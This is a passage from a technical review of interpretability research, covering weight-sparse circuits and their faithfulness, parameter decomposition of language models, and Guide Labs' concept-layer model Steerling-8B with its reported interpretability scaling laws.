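Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits in models trained on simple stories. He then gave the pruning method a nonsensical task, in which the next word after a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" should be "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The method shouldn't have found a good circuit for the nonsensical task at all, even a larger one.

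Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the gender of the first name, but if the two names always differ in gender, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also works. Drori pruned a model using only sentences whose names differed in gender, then tested the resulting circuits on sentences whose names shared a gender. The full model was right on 81% of these, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits were wrong nearly every time, which means they had used the second name.

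Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Drori attributes this to the pruning method, not to sparse training. He set the unused nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. His results are therefore a reason for caution about circuits of this type, but they don't show that the circuit for quotation marks is wrong.

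Researchers can test individual weights without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a quotation mark". To pass, a rule had to meet four conditions. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to repair at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could repair at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and work reliably on new passages.

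In the sparse Python model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed. Of two models from Drori with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In the smallest Pythia model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training makes single weights much easier to interpret, but even in the best model about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

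### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Unlike sparse training, which produces a new model, parameter decomposition starts from an existing one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The method tries to rewrite the weights as a sum of components so that each input needs only a few of them.

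The mixed copier shows why this could help. Its first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and there are at least two ways to split it:

| Split | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| By hidden neuron | rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) |
| By input | rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) | rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

On the input (3, 0), the network needs both components of the first split, because each supplies one hidden neuron. It needs only the first component of the second split, because the other multiplies x₂, which is zero. The second split therefore uses fewer components per input if x₁ or x₂ is often zero. It also separates the copying of x₁ from the copying of x₂, which no hidden neuron does.

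Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version in which every component is as large as the whole network. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, and trained the components so that the few most important ones could reproduce the network's output on that input. The method assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. This was approximately true of the small networks they studied, but they say it is an open question whether it is true of real ones.

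Large components use a lot of memory, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to much simpler ones. Each component belongs to one weight matrix and consists of two lists of numbers, v and u. It measures how far the activations point along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. A second network learns to predict how much each component matters for each token.

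Both methods had mainly handled toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a complete, if small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert words into activations and back. Apart from a small leftover term, they replace each weight matrix with

W′ = Σ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

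Here gᵢ is the predicted importance of component i for the current token. If gᵢ is 1, the component must stay fully on. If gᵢ is 0, the component can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should hardly change. During training, some of the values of m are random, while a search procedure picks others to change the output as much as possible.

Without this strict test, someone could cheat by inventing a separate component for every training text, making it reproduce the model's answer to that text, and declaring all the other components unnecessary. The result would be a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the model works. This table fails the test because switching on components meant for other texts would ruin the answer. The test also catches components that cancel each other out, like the two copies of x₁ in Hadad and colleagues' example. A commenter on Drori's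 post recommended the same kind of search for checking pruned circuits.

The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, of which an average token needs 205. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to "it" or to words like "and" and "but". In one layer, a pair of components makes several attention heads attend to recent words. Someone who studied those heads one at a time would see only part of this mechanism in each. Giving the method four times as many components didn't increase the number it used, whereas comparable tools for decomposing activations kept splitting their features into finer ones. Editing one component also changed the model's predictions of emoticons in a predictable way.

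However, the components don't fully reproduce the model. With only the necessary ones switched on, its predictions are about as good as the original model's were after 8–12% of its training. In the strict test, the search for harmful combinations does moderate damage after 20 steps, and after 320 steps it changes the output completely, using only components that are supposed to be unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues think some weakness of this kind is acceptable, since a thorough search can exploit random noise, but that their method should do better. They also haven't explained how the 205 components work together to produce a prediction.

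The largest model that anyone has partly decomposed is Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link each component to a feature of the activations, much like those in a sparse autoencoder. They train the components to reproduce the output of a single matrix, which takes less compute than tracing effects through the rest of the model. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a judge saw five texts, four for one component and one for another, and picked out the odd one 62% of the time. For components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the judge did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

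These comparisons covered one matrix in each model. Cao and colleagues also traced the Mary-and-John task through components in attention heads at several layers, but this is far from explaining a complete network of 8 billion parameters. They dropped the requirement that unnecessary components be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or worse results. Their components are easier to label but have passed a weaker test of whether they are the model's real mechanisms.

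### A layer of labelled concepts

The company Guide Labs builds the explanation into the model. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe, it first collected tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. Its main model, Steerling-8B, has an extra layer, the concept module, between the transformer and the matrix that scores the next word. The module rewrites the transformer's final activation as

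h = k + u + ε

where k comes from the labelled concepts, u from further concepts that the model discovers in training, and ε is whatever is left. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* gives the numbers as 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones. Since the scoring matrix only multiplies and adds, the score for a word y splits exactly into three parts:

score = W_y·k + W_y·u + W_y·ε

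A user can therefore see how much each labelled concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or weaken it.

In August 2026, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reported how four measures change with the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

- how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts
- how well it keeps labelled and discovered concepts separate
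- how much of each prediction passes through concepts and not through the remainder
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its label

The company trained families of models across a 1,000-fold range of computing and fitted each measure with

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^−α + A_D D^−β)

Here e is the value that the measure approaches as both P and D grow, and the other constants determine how fast it approaches that value. The sign is plus for errors, which fall, and minus for scores, which rise. Suppose a score has a limit of 0.90, and a model falls short by 0.20 because of its size and by 0.10 because of its data, and so scores 0.60. If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling either P or D halves the corresponding shortfall. A model four times as large would score 0.70, while the original model with four times the data would score 0.65. Both would take about the same amount of computing to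 train, because the computing needed is roughly proportional to P × D.

All four measures improved with more computing. Detection and separation depended mostly on model size, while the match with human labels depended mostly on data. The formula had an R² of 0.62 to 0.94, where 1 would mean it accounted for all the differences between the trained models. A simpler formula based only on total computing reached 0.49 to 0.75, but it has three adjustable constants instead of five, and a formula with more constants usually fits better. Predictions based on smaller models were close to Steerling-8B's results on three measures, and it did better than predicted on the fourth, separation.

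Guide Labs presents this as evidence against the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But the company is reporting on its own product, and its measures concern the layer it added. Training directly rewards detecting the labelled concepts and keeping the two groups separate, so it is unsurprising that larger models do both better.

The measures also don't show how the underlying transformer computed its final activation. A concept layer on top of Claude, for example, might list "arithmetic" as the source of the answer to 36 + 59 without revealing the two parallel paths that produced it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. But that module includes the discovered concepts as well as the labelled ones, so the labelled ones may account for much less.

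A commenter on *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model, worried that training concepts to match their labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this, because what passes through the concepts affects the word scores. But a concept labelled "law" may also carry other information. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tried to correct errors by changing the concept values in Steerling-8B, and also tested methods on an ordinary Qwen model. It concluded, in the words of its full title, that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations".

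### Does interpretability cost capability?

Before anyone built these models, there were reasons to expect them to perform worse than ordinary networks. In Bricken and colleagues' example, a neuron that represented two situations gave a lower loss than one that represented a single situation. In Liu and colleagues' toy models, stronger superposition gave better performance. Any training method that prevents such arrangements loses their benefits, unless the network has enough spare neurons not to need them.

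Gao and colleagues measured a large penalty for making networks less tangled, while Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls its own penalty "a fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module and found a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they expect this to fall below 1% in the largest models. Steerling-8B also came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison is weaker evidence about the penalty, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

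The two results are compatible because the methods restrict different things. Weight sparsity limits every connection in the network, while the concept module mainly constrains the last step before the output. The module sacrifices little capability partly because it doesn't limit how tangled the rest of the transformer can be. Parameter decomposition sacrifices none because it leaves the original model unchanged, but the simplified version makes worse predictions.

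The drawbacks of training less tangled networks are worth accepting only if ordinary networks are hard to read. Tigges and colleagues argue that the neurons in ordinary networks are already good enough units for interpretation, because a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, where a short description works best. If they are right, researchers may not need to train networks specially to find readable parts, but they would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

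Making a network less tangled by one measure can make it more tangled by another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention an earlier activation function, designed by Elhage and colleagues (2022), that made more neurons each respond to a single recognisable concept without hurting performance. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply.

Gao and colleagues found a clear case of this when they tried replacing each node in their sparse models' circuits with a switch that has only two values. If this works, a reader needs to explain only when the node is on, not how strongly it activates. Sparser models had smaller circuits, but their nodes were generally harder to replace with switches. With fewer connections, a node may have to carry more information in the strength of its activation, as the bracket counter does when it represents depth. Training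 a model for longer improved its predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

Some of the sparse models' complexity can also move into a table that doesn't count towards circuit size. The table has an entry for every pair of tokens and records which token tends to follow which. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store this information. The table is easy to understand, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has about 4.2 million entries.

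Researchers could test whether Steerling-8B's concept module makes the transformer beneath it less tangled. They could decompose the same layers in models with and without the module, at several sizes, and compare how many components a typical token needs for equally accurate predictions. If the models with the module need just as many components as those without it, rather than fewer, the module has only made the last step easier to read.
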